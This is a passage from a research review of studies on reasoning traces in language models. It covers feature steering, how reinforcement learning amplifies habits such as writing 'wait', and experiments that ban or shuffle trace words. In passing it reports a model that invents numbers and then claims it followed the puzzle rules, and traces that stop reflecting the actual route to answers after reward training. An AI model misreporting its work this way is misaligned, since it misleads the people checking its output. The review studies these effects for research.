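All eight behaviours became more common at +10 and less common at −10. The table shows the change in the average count per trace, compared with no steering:

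| Behaviour | At +10 | At −10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | +2.20 | −0.83 |
| Perspective shift | +1.16 | −0.97 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.06 | −1.35 |
| Reconciliation | +0.42 | −0.05 |
| Verification | +5.82 | −2.30 |
| Backtracking | +0.88 | −1.14 |
| Subgoal setting | +0.62 | −0.17 |
| Backward chaining | +0.81 | −0.35 |

The figures for the four conversational behaviours adjust for trace length, but those for the four cognitive behaviours are unadjusted differences. Verification rose by far the most, as it would if the model simply tried about six more sums per puzzle.

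Steering affected accuracy very unevenly. At −10, it removed more than two checks and one backtrack from the average trace, yet accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, close to what chance could produce with this many puzzles. If checking and backtracking contributed much to the model's ordinary reasoning, losing them should have lowered accuracy more. Perhaps the 27% of puzzles the model solved without steering were mostly easy ones that needed little search.

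Kim and colleagues used another mediation analysis to divide up the gain at +10. They estimated a direct effect of 0.228, or about 23 percentage points, and an effect of 0.066 through the four cognitive behaviours. They interpret the direct effect as better exploration of possible solutions. But it includes any gain that the four cognitive counts don't account for, so some of it could have come through the conversational behaviours, which the analysis leaves out, or through longer traces. The researchers set the steering strength themselves, so they can attribute the total gain to steering, but their division of it depends on behaviours they only observed.

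Steering at +10 also activated a wider range of features. After adjusting for length, the average trace activated about 316 more of the 5,455 features labelled personality-related and 391 more of the 15,436 labelled expertise-related. Activity was also spread more evenly among these features. Relative to the size of each group, the increase was larger for personality (5.8%) than for expertise (2.5%), as the authors' account would predict.

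This is still weak evidence of more voices. Kim and colleagues name three personality features as more active. One of them, feature 26139, has two conflicting labels, and another, feature 14476, is also in the expertise list, where it is labeled as mentions of quantities and their units. The study also doesn't report whether features outside the personality and expertise groups became more varied, as would happen if the text had simply become more varied. And if the activations were recorded with the steering direction still added, some features may have responded to that direction rather than to the text.

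### The traces before and after

The paper prints three attempts at making 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77:

| Steering | Final answer | Actual value | Numbers not in the puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | (46 + 54) / 2 + 77 − 27 | 100 | 2, 27 |
| 0 | (77 − 46) + (54 / 2.5) + (52 × 1.5) − 3 | 127.6 | 2.5, 1.5, 3 |
| +10 | (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) | 75 | None |

The unsteered trace is one short paragraph in which the model invents the numbers it needs and then says it has followed the rules. The trace at −10 is similar, except that the model also miscopies 52 as 54.

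The trace at +10 is many times longer, even though the printed version omits a long stretch of attempts. The model works through differences, products and quotients, and several times rejects an idea that would need a number it doesn't have. It finds both halves of the solution early. It adds 46 and 54 to get 100 while working out the total, and soon afterwards it considers 52 − 77 but rejects it because the result is negative. It combines the two only much later, then checks the arithmetic and confirms that it has used each number once.

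Persistence seems to explain this success better than debate. "Wait" usually introduces the next idea or a check, and seldom an objection. The word "oh", which the feature supposedly represents, appears only once in the printed text, just after the model finds the answer.

### Conversation or a switch to long reasoning

Steering may have switched on a whole style of reasoning that the model had already learned. The best evidence comes from another study of the same model, *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), which prints the beginning of an unsteered answer to a problem about coordinates. It opens "Okay, so I have this problem where I need to" and continues for about 1,500 tokens. The Countdown trace at +10 opens with the same ten words.

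The unsteered trace may be the unusual one. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B normally reasons at length, but the Countdown prompt's instruction to show its work inside tags may have led it to write a short, tidy solution. Steering would then have restored its usual style, which includes trying many options, checking them, and writing "wait" and "hmm". Accuracy and conversation would rise together even if the conversational phrases contributed nothing to accuracy.

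This would be easy to test. Researchers could start each trace with "Okay, so I have this problem" and let the unsteered model continue. If accuracy rose to about 55%, the surprise feature would have done little more than select the style. They could also compare steered and unsteered traces that both begin in the long style, to see whether the feature adds anything beyond the style.

Kim and colleagues partly answer this objection by adjusting the conversational counts for length. Steered traces had more questions and conflicts than unsteered traces of similar length, so the longer text doesn't fully explain the change in style. But the adjustment doesn't apply to accuracy, so the extra length may still explain much of the improvement in solving puzzles. Adjusting for length also wouldn't separate conversation from other parts of the same style, such as checking whether a number is allowed.

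### The comparison with random features

Any large change to a model's activations might affect its accuracy, so Kim and colleagues also steered with 300 conversational and 300 non-conversational features, all chosen at random. The model attempted 16 puzzles with each feature. Its accuracy was on average 4.17 percentage points higher with conversational features than with non-conversational ones (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8).

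This is the study's best evidence against the objection that feature 30939 was a lucky pick, because nobody selected these features by hand. It suggests that something about conversational features helps on this task. But the effect is far smaller than the 27.7-point gain from feature 30939, so being conversational probably explains only a small part of what that feature does. The 4.17-point gap is also between two groups of steered attempts, so it could mean that conversational features helped more, or partly that they did less damage.

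The conversational features also had to be active near the start of sentences, while those in the other group only had to have a below-average share of conversational passages. Features active there may have more influence on what the model does next, whether or not they are conversational. Choosing both groups from features active near the start of sentences would remove this difference.

The experiment also can't show how unusual feature 30939 is. Each feature was tested on only 16 puzzles, so luck matters a great deal. If steering any of the 300 features in a group left the model's true accuracy at 27%, the model would still solve at least nine puzzles with about four of them, enough to match its rate with feature 30939. Retesting the best random features on all 1,024 puzzles would show whether many others work as well.

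### How the answers were scored

A small language model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, graded the answers. Kim and colleagues count an answer as correct if its final value matches the target, and don't mention checking that it uses only the given numbers. By that standard, 77 − 2 would be a correct way to make 75 in the puzzle above, even though the puzzle contains no 2.

The published traces don't show whether this happened, because both wrong answers also have the wrong value. Loose marking could even have hidden part of the benefit of steering, since in the printed example the unsteered model invented numbers while the steered model checked for invented numbers. The marker could also have made arithmetic mistakes or accepted a confident claim without checking it. A few lines of code could remove the doubt by checking both the value and the numbers used.

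### Other experiments that steer reasoning

Galichin and colleagues looked for reasoning features without considering conversation. They compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with standard solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were typical of the traces and expressed doubt, reflection or exploration. They then searched the 65,536 features of an autoencoder trained partly on reasoning traces for those active around the ten words. After reading examples for the 200 best candidates, they kept 46. None of the 46 had a close match in the base model, though other researchers have traced reasoning features back to base models.

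In a first test on MATH-500, steering improved accuracy by at least half a point for nine of the 46 features. It made little difference or did slight harm for 29, and lowered accuracy by up to four points for the other eight. Galichin and colleagues then tested the best nine more fully, along with feature 3942, which shortens traces. The table shows the accuracy of the majority answer from four attempts, with the average number of tokens in thousands:

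| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Most of the features that raised accuracy also lengthened the traces, but feature 61104, which the researchers associate with uncertainty, raised accuracy on all three benchmarks with slightly shorter traces. This supports Kim and colleagues because it suggests that steering towards expressions of doubt can help without making the model write more. But the evidence is thin. The 13.4-point gain on AIME 2024 is only four problems out of 30, and the researchers had picked nine of the ten features because they did well on MATH-500.

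The gains were also much smaller than the doubling on Countdown. This fits the idea that steering switches the model's style, since a model that already reasons at length has less to gain from the switch. But the tasks also differ, and MATH-500 leaves little room for improvement, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even a successful steering experiment doesn't establish what a feature represents. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that were more active on reasoning traces than on ordinary web text. They took text that contained no reasoning and inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each feature. This alone activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. In DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, it activated 77 of 100 features chosen with one set of traces and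 59 of 100 chosen with another.

For each of 248 remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning text designed to activate the feature and paraphrased real reasoning to avoid activating it. None passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was strict, and Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features that no single-feature test would find.

They offer a mathematical reason for the pattern. Suppose an activation on reasoning text is a·v + b·g, where v is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait" and g is the varied content of the reasoning, spread over k − 1 other directions. The autoencoder can represent the cue with one feature, but the content would need many weak features, and the penalty on using features tends to set those to zero. With a penalty of strength λ, the amount of content that remains shrinks exponentially as (k − 1)λ² grows. An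 autoencoder may therefore pick out the words that accompany reasoning more easily than the reasoning itself.

Ma and colleagues didn't test feature 30939, but their token test would suit it well. If adding "Oh!" to a recipe or a legal notice activates the feature as strongly as real conversation does, the feature probably detects a word rather than an exchange between perspectives. Steering with such a feature could still improve accuracy by making the model write words that usually come before another attempt. In a small test on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, Ma and colleagues steered with three features, which left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. One cut the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%.

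Other groups have improved or redirected reasoning by steering without using conversational features. In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues used features from ordinary step-by-step reasoning to strengthen a model's reasoning without outside training data. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* starts with features that make the keywords of a particular reasoning strategy more likely. Because these features are also identified through words, they may also work by changing the style.

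Herrmann (2026) came closer to testing for several voices by tracking how strongly a model's activations matched directions for different personas as it wrote. These patterns helped predict whether the answer would be right. Steering persona directions differently depending on the paragraph improved accuracy in three of four models. This kind of steering fits the idea of perspectives taking turns better than constant steering towards surprise does, although a persona direction may also represent a writing style.

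Future tests could use the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 instead of a distilled model. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced openly available sparse autoencoders for it. Steering the full model is harder, since Goodfire needed new techniques to do it, but it would test the surprise feature's counterpart in Kim and colleagues' main example.

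## Other training experiments: does reward create these habits or amplify them?

Kim and colleagues didn't report how conversational their small base model was before reinforcement learning, so their data can't show whether reward created the habit or amplified it. Other groups have looked for reasoning habits in base models, and one of them ran nearly the same experiment.

### Two base models on the same puzzle

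Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, designed the set-up that the 2026 study largely reused. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with PPO for 250 steps, sampling four attempts per puzzle. Both models started with low accuracy. Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate from about step 30, and it finished at about 60% accuracy. Llama reached only about 30%.

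The researchers traced this difference to habits the models had before training. They used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to count the four cognitive behaviours in the untrained models. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama, and it already verified and backtracked a fair amount. Even the far larger Llama-3.1-70B showed all four less often than the small Qwen, and it seldom backtracked. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories".

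They tested this by priming Llama with example traces before reinforcement learning:

| What Llama first trained on | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder text as long as the real examples | About 30–35% |
| All four behaviours | As good as Qwen or better |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | The same as with right answers |

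The result with wrong answers shows that Llama didn't need correct solutions to copy. The result with placeholder text shows that more room to write isn't enough, although meaningless filler is a weak control. Ordinary arithmetic of the same length, without backtracking, would have been a stronger one.

In their dialogue experiment, Kim and colleagues never tested a single voice that tries, fails and corrects itself. Gandhi and colleagues came close to testing this by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write traces with particular behaviours, without asking for speakers or personas. Llama primed on these traces caught up with Qwen at around 60%, whereas the dialogue-primed Llama in the 2026 study had reached 40% by step 150. The examples and training differ too much to rank the two methods, but Llama evidently didn't need characters to make a large gain.

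Priming on Countdown might have taught Llama something specific to Countdown, so the researchers also tried general mathematical text. They took web documents that contained the four behaviours and others that mostly lacked them, and had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both sets in the same format. They then trained one copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the first set and another on the same amount of the second. After reinforcement learning, the first copy performed about as well as Qwen, while the second improved little. The gap can't come from imitating Qwen's writing, because Qwen rewrote both sets. So the text a model is trained on before reinforcement learning can determine how much it improves with reward.

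This evidence all concerns cognitive behaviours, and nobody counted conversational ones. But the two kinds overlap so much in the 2026 study's scoring that its judge would very probably have labelled some of the untrained Qwen's output as conversation as well.

Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one calculation after another until it found the answer. In the 2026 run, which used the same model, puzzle and algorithm, conflicts kept rising. Chance or different judges could explain the discrepancy. Gandhi and colleagues' model ended at about the same accuracy after dropping much of its commentary, so it is hard to argue that the commentary was essential.

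### Second thoughts before any reward

DeepSeek-V3-Base is the most relevant model here, because DeepSeek built both R1-Zero and R1 on it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested it on 500 competition problems with R1-Zero's prompt template. The base model already wrote a fair number of self-reflections, with phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek found that R1-Zero almost never used "wait" early in training. The two findings are compatible, because a list of phrases catches reflections that a count of one word misses. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, though its reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate.

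*From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports a similar pattern at 1.5 billion parameters. The pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B did reflect on its own work, but rarely, and far less often than a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Its internal activity also differed between reflective and non-reflective states.

Some base models can also correct themselves even though they don't habitually do so. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models a line of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let them continue. Models recovered from such errors at many points during pretraining, well before any reinforcement learning. Because the researchers supplied the "Wait," the test shows that models can correct themselves but provides little evidence of how often they would do so unprompted. Reward might turn this existing ability into a new habit.

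### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out when one of these habits first appears. It counts the word "wait" in the output of 120 models and training checkpoints, mostly on MATH-500. The judge in the 2026 society-of-thought study used "wait" as one sign of a new perspective.

The researchers looked at 18 cases of reinforcement learning applied directly to base models that hardly ever wrote "wait." Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of the 18, "wait" stayed below 0.05 per thousand tokens, or one in 20,000, and other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't take its place. By contrast, 13 of the 14 models built from such bases and fine-tuned on reasoning traces adopted the word, typically using it about 3.5 times per thousand tokens.

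OLMo-3's developers released its intermediate checkpoints, which show that self-questioning began before reinforcement learning and increased during it. After the main stage of pretraining, the model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per thousand tokens. The rate rose to 4.03 after the next stage, mid-training, which used a more selective mixture that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on the finished base model then raised the rate from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0, and it ended at 12.4.

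Reward doesn't always multiply an existing habit. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own recipe for 400 steps, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, while the developers' recipe had raised it 1.58-fold by that point. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model picked up the word, then lost it during reinforcement learning, with no occurrences in about three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. It lost the word even with a much higher length limit, so pressure to write less wasn't the reason. The word probably didn't help the model reach correct answers, so nothing kept it in use when training favoured other ways of writing.

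These findings complicate the interpretation of the 2026 training run, which also used a Qwen2.5 base model. On mathematics, models from this family improved greatly without adopting the usual words of self-interruption, such as "wait". This makes it more likely that the run's rising conflict counts came from plain guess-and-check. However, models may use different language on Countdown than on ordinary mathematics problems, and a model can reconsider a step without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues stress that they measured the use of a word, not the behaviour behind it.

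### Steering base models towards reasoning

Other researchers have looked inside base models for the machinery of reasoning. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could recover by steering its base model. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a very small sparse autoencoder on sentences from the reasoning model's traces. Its 5 to 15 features serve as categories of reasoning step.
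2. For each category, they find a direction in the base model that pushes it towards what the reasoning model would write.
3. They let the base model write. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the matching direction steers the base model.

The share of the gap that this recovers is

(accuracy of steered base − accuracy of base) ÷ (accuracy of reasoning model − accuracy of base).

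Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B was trained with reinforcement learning but not fine-tuned on traces. On MATH-500, its base model scored 61.1%, the steered base model 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, so steering recovered about 60% of the gap. Across four models trained this way and three mathematics benchmarks, it recovered an average of 76%. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, although their listed results for all three benchmarks average closer to 8%.

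They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Control tests on two of the models suggest that the categories matter. Choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the learned directions with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

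Saying that the base models "know how to reason" is still generous, because the reasoning model always determines when to steer and the researchers fitted the directions to its text. On the two harder benchmarks, steering recovered only about half the gap for the 7-billion-parameter model and 50% to 60% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The researchers acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models might also reflect a failure to find the right directions.

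Three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B allow a comparison in which the base stays the same. The last column averages the three benchmarks.

| Model | Training after the base | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens (Kou and colleagues) | Gap recovered by steering (Venhoff and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | Below 0.01 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 3.25 | 20% |
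| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 4.42 | 20% |

By both measures, QwQ-32B resembles the distilled model much more than the one trained by reward alone. This counts against the 2026 study's broader claim, because QwQ-32B is one of its two main examples and had larger conversational differences than DeepSeek-R1. The three training recipes differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the demonstrations are a likelier source of QwQ-32B's self-interruptions than the reward.

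Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the same distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama in which Kim and colleagues steered the surprise feature. They ran its reasoning traces through both the distilled model and the original Llama base. In each model, they averaged the activations from shortly before the text backtracks and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction associated with backtracking. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means identical).

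Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as adding the distilled model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. So the base model already represented something relevant, but only the distilled model used it to backtrack. This is consistent with Venhoff and colleagues' results for this pair, in which steering the base model recovered almost none of the gap.

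Ward and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They tested one model, and the direction was often active when no backtracking followed. The model also learned by distillation, so the result concerns what imitation builds on. Adding random noise to the distilled model's activations also made it write "wait" more often. This suggests that the model starts to reconsider fairly easily, which matters for interpreting the surprise feature.

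### Selection among existing styles

Selection is easier to see directly when we know exactly what a model learned before reinforcement learning. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, on general mathematical text mixed with varying amounts of several question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning then amplified one of the styles in the mixture and made the others collapse.

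*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar experiment with models that had learned more than one reasoning pattern. One pattern, forward-style reasoning, suited evaluation problems, and another suited inversion problems. The researchers varied the share of evaluation problems during reinforcement learning from 50% to 90%. Accuracy became nearly perfect each time, and the share of forward-style reasoning closely matched the share of evaluation problems. A pattern could therefore become much more common simply because the model had learned which problems it suited and was trained on more of those problems.

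Countdown is an extreme case of such a skewed mixture, because trial and error suits almost every puzzle in it. If Qwen already had a style of proposing an answer, criticizing it and trying again, training only on Countdown would make that style look like the model's general way of thinking.

The experiments with random rewards suggest that a style may even spread without being useful. *Probe with Participation Trophies* tracks this effect through the training of the OLMo-2 model. Early pretraining checkpoints barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Later ones improved when the rewards were correct. During mid-training, the model reached a stage where some runs did well even with random rewards.

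According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards combined with clipping mainly change how widely a model spreads its choices. It also warns that Qwen's mathematical models are very sensitive to the prompt, and that omitting the usual instruction to box the final answer can substantially change their accuracy before training. Some apparent gains in reasoning may therefore come from better formatting. Anyone testing the 2026 result with a random reward would need to keep the prompt fixed.

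### What reward may add

Reinforcement learning does more than adjust the frequency of old habits. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error inserted | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| No error | 19.9% | 25.4% |

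The model became much more likely to interrupt itself after a mistake and only slightly more likely to do so without one. It inherited the word it uses to interrupt itself, but reward seems to have made it better at detecting errors. Kim and colleagues need this sort of change, in which a conversational habit becomes more useful, although detecting an error doesn't require a second voice.

The one exception among the 18 cases is Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it wrote the word 0.29 times per thousand tokens, more than a hundred times as often, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent, because Qwen3's pretraining included extra synthetic and reasoning data. Selection could account for the rise, since seven doublings are enough for a hundredfold increase. But a word this rare would count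 as absent under most practical definitions, so reward can sometimes turn a habit that almost nobody would have noticed into a common one.

New combinations of old skills are harder to rule out. A model that could already check a result and switch methods might learn to do both in a new sequence, and counting either habit would not reveal this. The half of the gap that Venhoff and colleagues couldn't recover in their larger models could reflect such combinations. Most of this evidence also comes from mathematics and from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Much longer training, or tasks that require combining skills in unfamiliar ways, might produce strategies that these experiments were unlikely to find.

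More training doesn't guarantee these habits, however. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for right answers only. The model stopped improving after about 120 steps, and eight times as many training problems made no significant difference. They also found that verification, backtracking and other forms of self-reflection contributed very little to solving the problems that only the trained model could solve.

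Criticism from outside the trace worked better. Of the training problems that the model had failed all four times, it fixed about 7% when told that its answer was wrong and 55% when given a step-by-step critique of its solution. A critique can supply information that a model lacks when it checks its own work.

Gandhi and colleagues found self-correction far more valuable on Countdown, so findings from that puzzle may exaggerate how much it helps elsewhere.

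### Has anyone repeated the 2026 result?

No other group seems to have published a replication by early December 2026, on either the original models or newer and larger ones. The closest follow-up is *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), a study of persona directions. It tracked eight reasoning roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, in the activations of four finished models. It included no base model and no reinforcement learning, so it can't show where the roles came from.

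The study by Herrmann and colleagues offers only weak support for the idea that the roles matter. Random directions predicted right answers about as well as the persona directions. Steering by role raised accuracy by only one to four points in three models and lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth. In the instruction-tuned model, the "explorer" role was nearly absent from the text even though its direction stayed active. The model might have been exploring without showing it in the text, or the direction might represent something less specific than exploring. Herrmann and colleagues add that their term "polylogue" doesn't imply separate agents or voices.

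The Llama training was part of the original study, although *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an independent walk-through on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a replication. Without behaviour counts for Llama, the training can't replicate the finding that conversation increases under reward.

### What to count in the base model

The same article gives two possible reasons why the traces resemble human conversation. Conversation may be the best way to reason, or it may be so common in the training data that it serves as a good enough substitute. Conversational reasoning could increase under reward in either case, so an increase doesn't show which explanation is right. Base models are trained on plenty of dialogue, but visible self-correction is less common in some of their training text. Gandhi and colleagues found little verification or backtracking in a sample of 200,000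 mathematical web documents. Reward may therefore have reinforced a way of writing that Qwen had learned from ordinary conversation but seldom used for arithmetic.

Researchers could check with little compute whether Qwen-2.5-3B had the habit before reinforcement learning. They would give the original model the same prompt and the same 1,024 puzzles, and begin each attempt inside the think tags so that bad formatting couldn't hide the behaviour. Thirty attempts per puzzle would make about 30,000 in all. If a behaviour never appeared in those attempts, researchers could be 95% confident that its true rate was below about 1 in 10,000 (3/n for n attempts).

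At that rate, the 128,000 attempts in the original run would have contained about 13 examples if nothing had changed, with hardly any among the early successes. A large increase from such a low rate would be good evidence that reward had produced something new, at least in practice. Amplification would be the obvious explanation if the behaviour had already appeared in one attempt in a hundred before training.

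Step 40 would be a good point to compare the success rates of attempts with and without the behaviour, since 30,000 attempts would then include about 1,800 successes. If the rates were equal, the behaviour would have no advantage for reward to reinforce, and its later rise would need another explanation.

Researchers shouldn't rely on a judge model alone to count these habits. Kou and colleagues had experts and two judge models label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some written by the base model and some by the model after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised an earlier step rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% after reinforcement learning. One judge's labels gave similar figures, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labeled sentences in the base model's text as revisions when the experts didn't.

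## Experiments that delete or replace the words of a trace

An OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still called the science of AI reasoning "far from settled". Researchers can test what a model's written steps contribute by deleting or replacing them and checking whether its answers get worse.

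### Mazes solved after irrelevant traces

The most drastic replacement comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) chose a task in which a program can check every step of a trace. The model gets a map of a 30 × 30 maze as text and has to write a list of moves from start to goal. Any legal route counts as correct, even if it isn't the shortest.

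The traces come from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Each entry in the trace names a cell that A\* has just discovered or finished with, along with its g and h. The trace is therefore a full record of the search, dead ends included.

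The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and a correct route. For other models they shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the right route but a record of searching a different maze. The table shows the share of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved:

| Training data | Trained and tested on mazes without loops | Trained and tested on mazes with random walls | Trained on random walls, tested on cave-like mazes |
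| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routes only | 10.0% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Shuffled traces | 83.3% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, but they did at least as well in all three comparisons. They must have found the route in their internal activity, perhaps while writing about some other maze. Jacob Pfau and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2024. Their small models solved certain artificial problems when they wrote rows of dots in place of reasoning, but failed when they had to answer immediately. The models needed special training to use the dots.

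Shuffled traces carry more information than dots, since they still show what a proper search looks like. Consistency seems to matter too. In a smaller experiment, shuffling a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but shuffling most or all of them brought it back up. *Position* (2025), a paper by the same group, suggests that a model may benefit from having a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the pattern means.

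Valmeekam and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning. The model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes improved from solving 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes that came after a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, validity rose slightly. Rewarding answers therefore doesn't reliably keep the written steps meaningful, which weakens any argument that text must be useful because it remains after such training.

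The experiment shows that a model can learn to do without a relevant trace, but not that a model trained on relevant text ignores that text. The standard for validity was also strict, because one wrong entry among thousands makes a trace invalid. And a network may find a route through a small maze internally but still need to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation. The researchers got largely similar results when they fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B, but that test also used mazes.

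### Three accounts of the dialogue

Search records contain no questions or objections, so the mazes bear only indirectly on conversation. Kim and colleagues take no side on what the voices in a trace are, but an independent analysis of their study lists three possibilities that would all fit its results. It doesn't work out what each one predicts for experiments like these, but the predictions would probably be as follows:

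| Account | What the dialogue is | If researchers ban its usual words | If researchers weaken the questioning itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful phrases | Ways of writing that help the model reason and only look like human conversation | Accuracy falls, unless other phrases work as well | Accuracy falls |
| Represented roles | The visible part of an exchange among reasoning roles that the model represents internally | The roles continue in other words, and accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
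| By-product | What the text looks like when the model combines its internal hypotheses and strategies | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |

The maze results fit the by-product account best, because the models solved the problem without writing about it. They also fit the useful-phrases account if a familiar form helps regardless of its content.

### Banning "wait"

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped reasoning models from writing the words that usually introduce second thoughts. Each time the model chose a token, they gave the banned tokens such low scores that it would almost never pick them. They chose the banned words from those that QwQ-32B used often, and the list includes "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "alternatively", "check", "maybe" and "oh".

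This experiment is close to a direct test of the 2026 study's measure, because the ban covers every word and phrase that the judge's prompt lists as a sign of a new perspective, except "actually". QwQ-32B is also one of the study's two main examples. The table shows accuracy without and with the ban, averaged over five runs, and the reduction in length. AMC 2023 is an easier mathematics competition than AIME.

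| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (30% shorter) | 73.3% → 71.3% (16% shorter) | 66.7% → 68.0% (31% shorter) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (28% shorter) | 70.0% → 69.3% (26% shorter) | 59.3% → 62.7% (23% shorter) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (13% shorter) | 81.3% → 83.3% (16% shorter) | 66.7% → 64.4% (14% shorter) |

QwQ-32B did about as well with the words banned. The benchmarks are small (AIME has 30 problems a year), so the ban could still lower accuracy by a few points. It may also have raised scores without improving the reasoning, because Wang and colleagues counted an attempt as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before finishing, and shorter traces reach that limit less often.

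The rest of the trace did matter. When the researchers instead prompted QwQ-32B to skip its thinking and gave it a budget of 10,000 tokens, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 46.7%.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, tried a similar ban on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH-500, its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter and its accuracy barely changed at any level of difficulty. Without the ban, the model's wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as its right ones. That alone doesn't show that the words cause errors, since harder problems would lead to more of these words and more wrong answers.

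Ding and colleagues also inserted a single "wait" into 100 responses that had none. Over the next 20 positions, the model became about 100 times as likely to write the word again. A long run of apparent objections may therefore be partly due to the model's tendency to repeat the word, which is another reason not to count each conflict in a trace as a separate disagreement.

### Where the bans do harm

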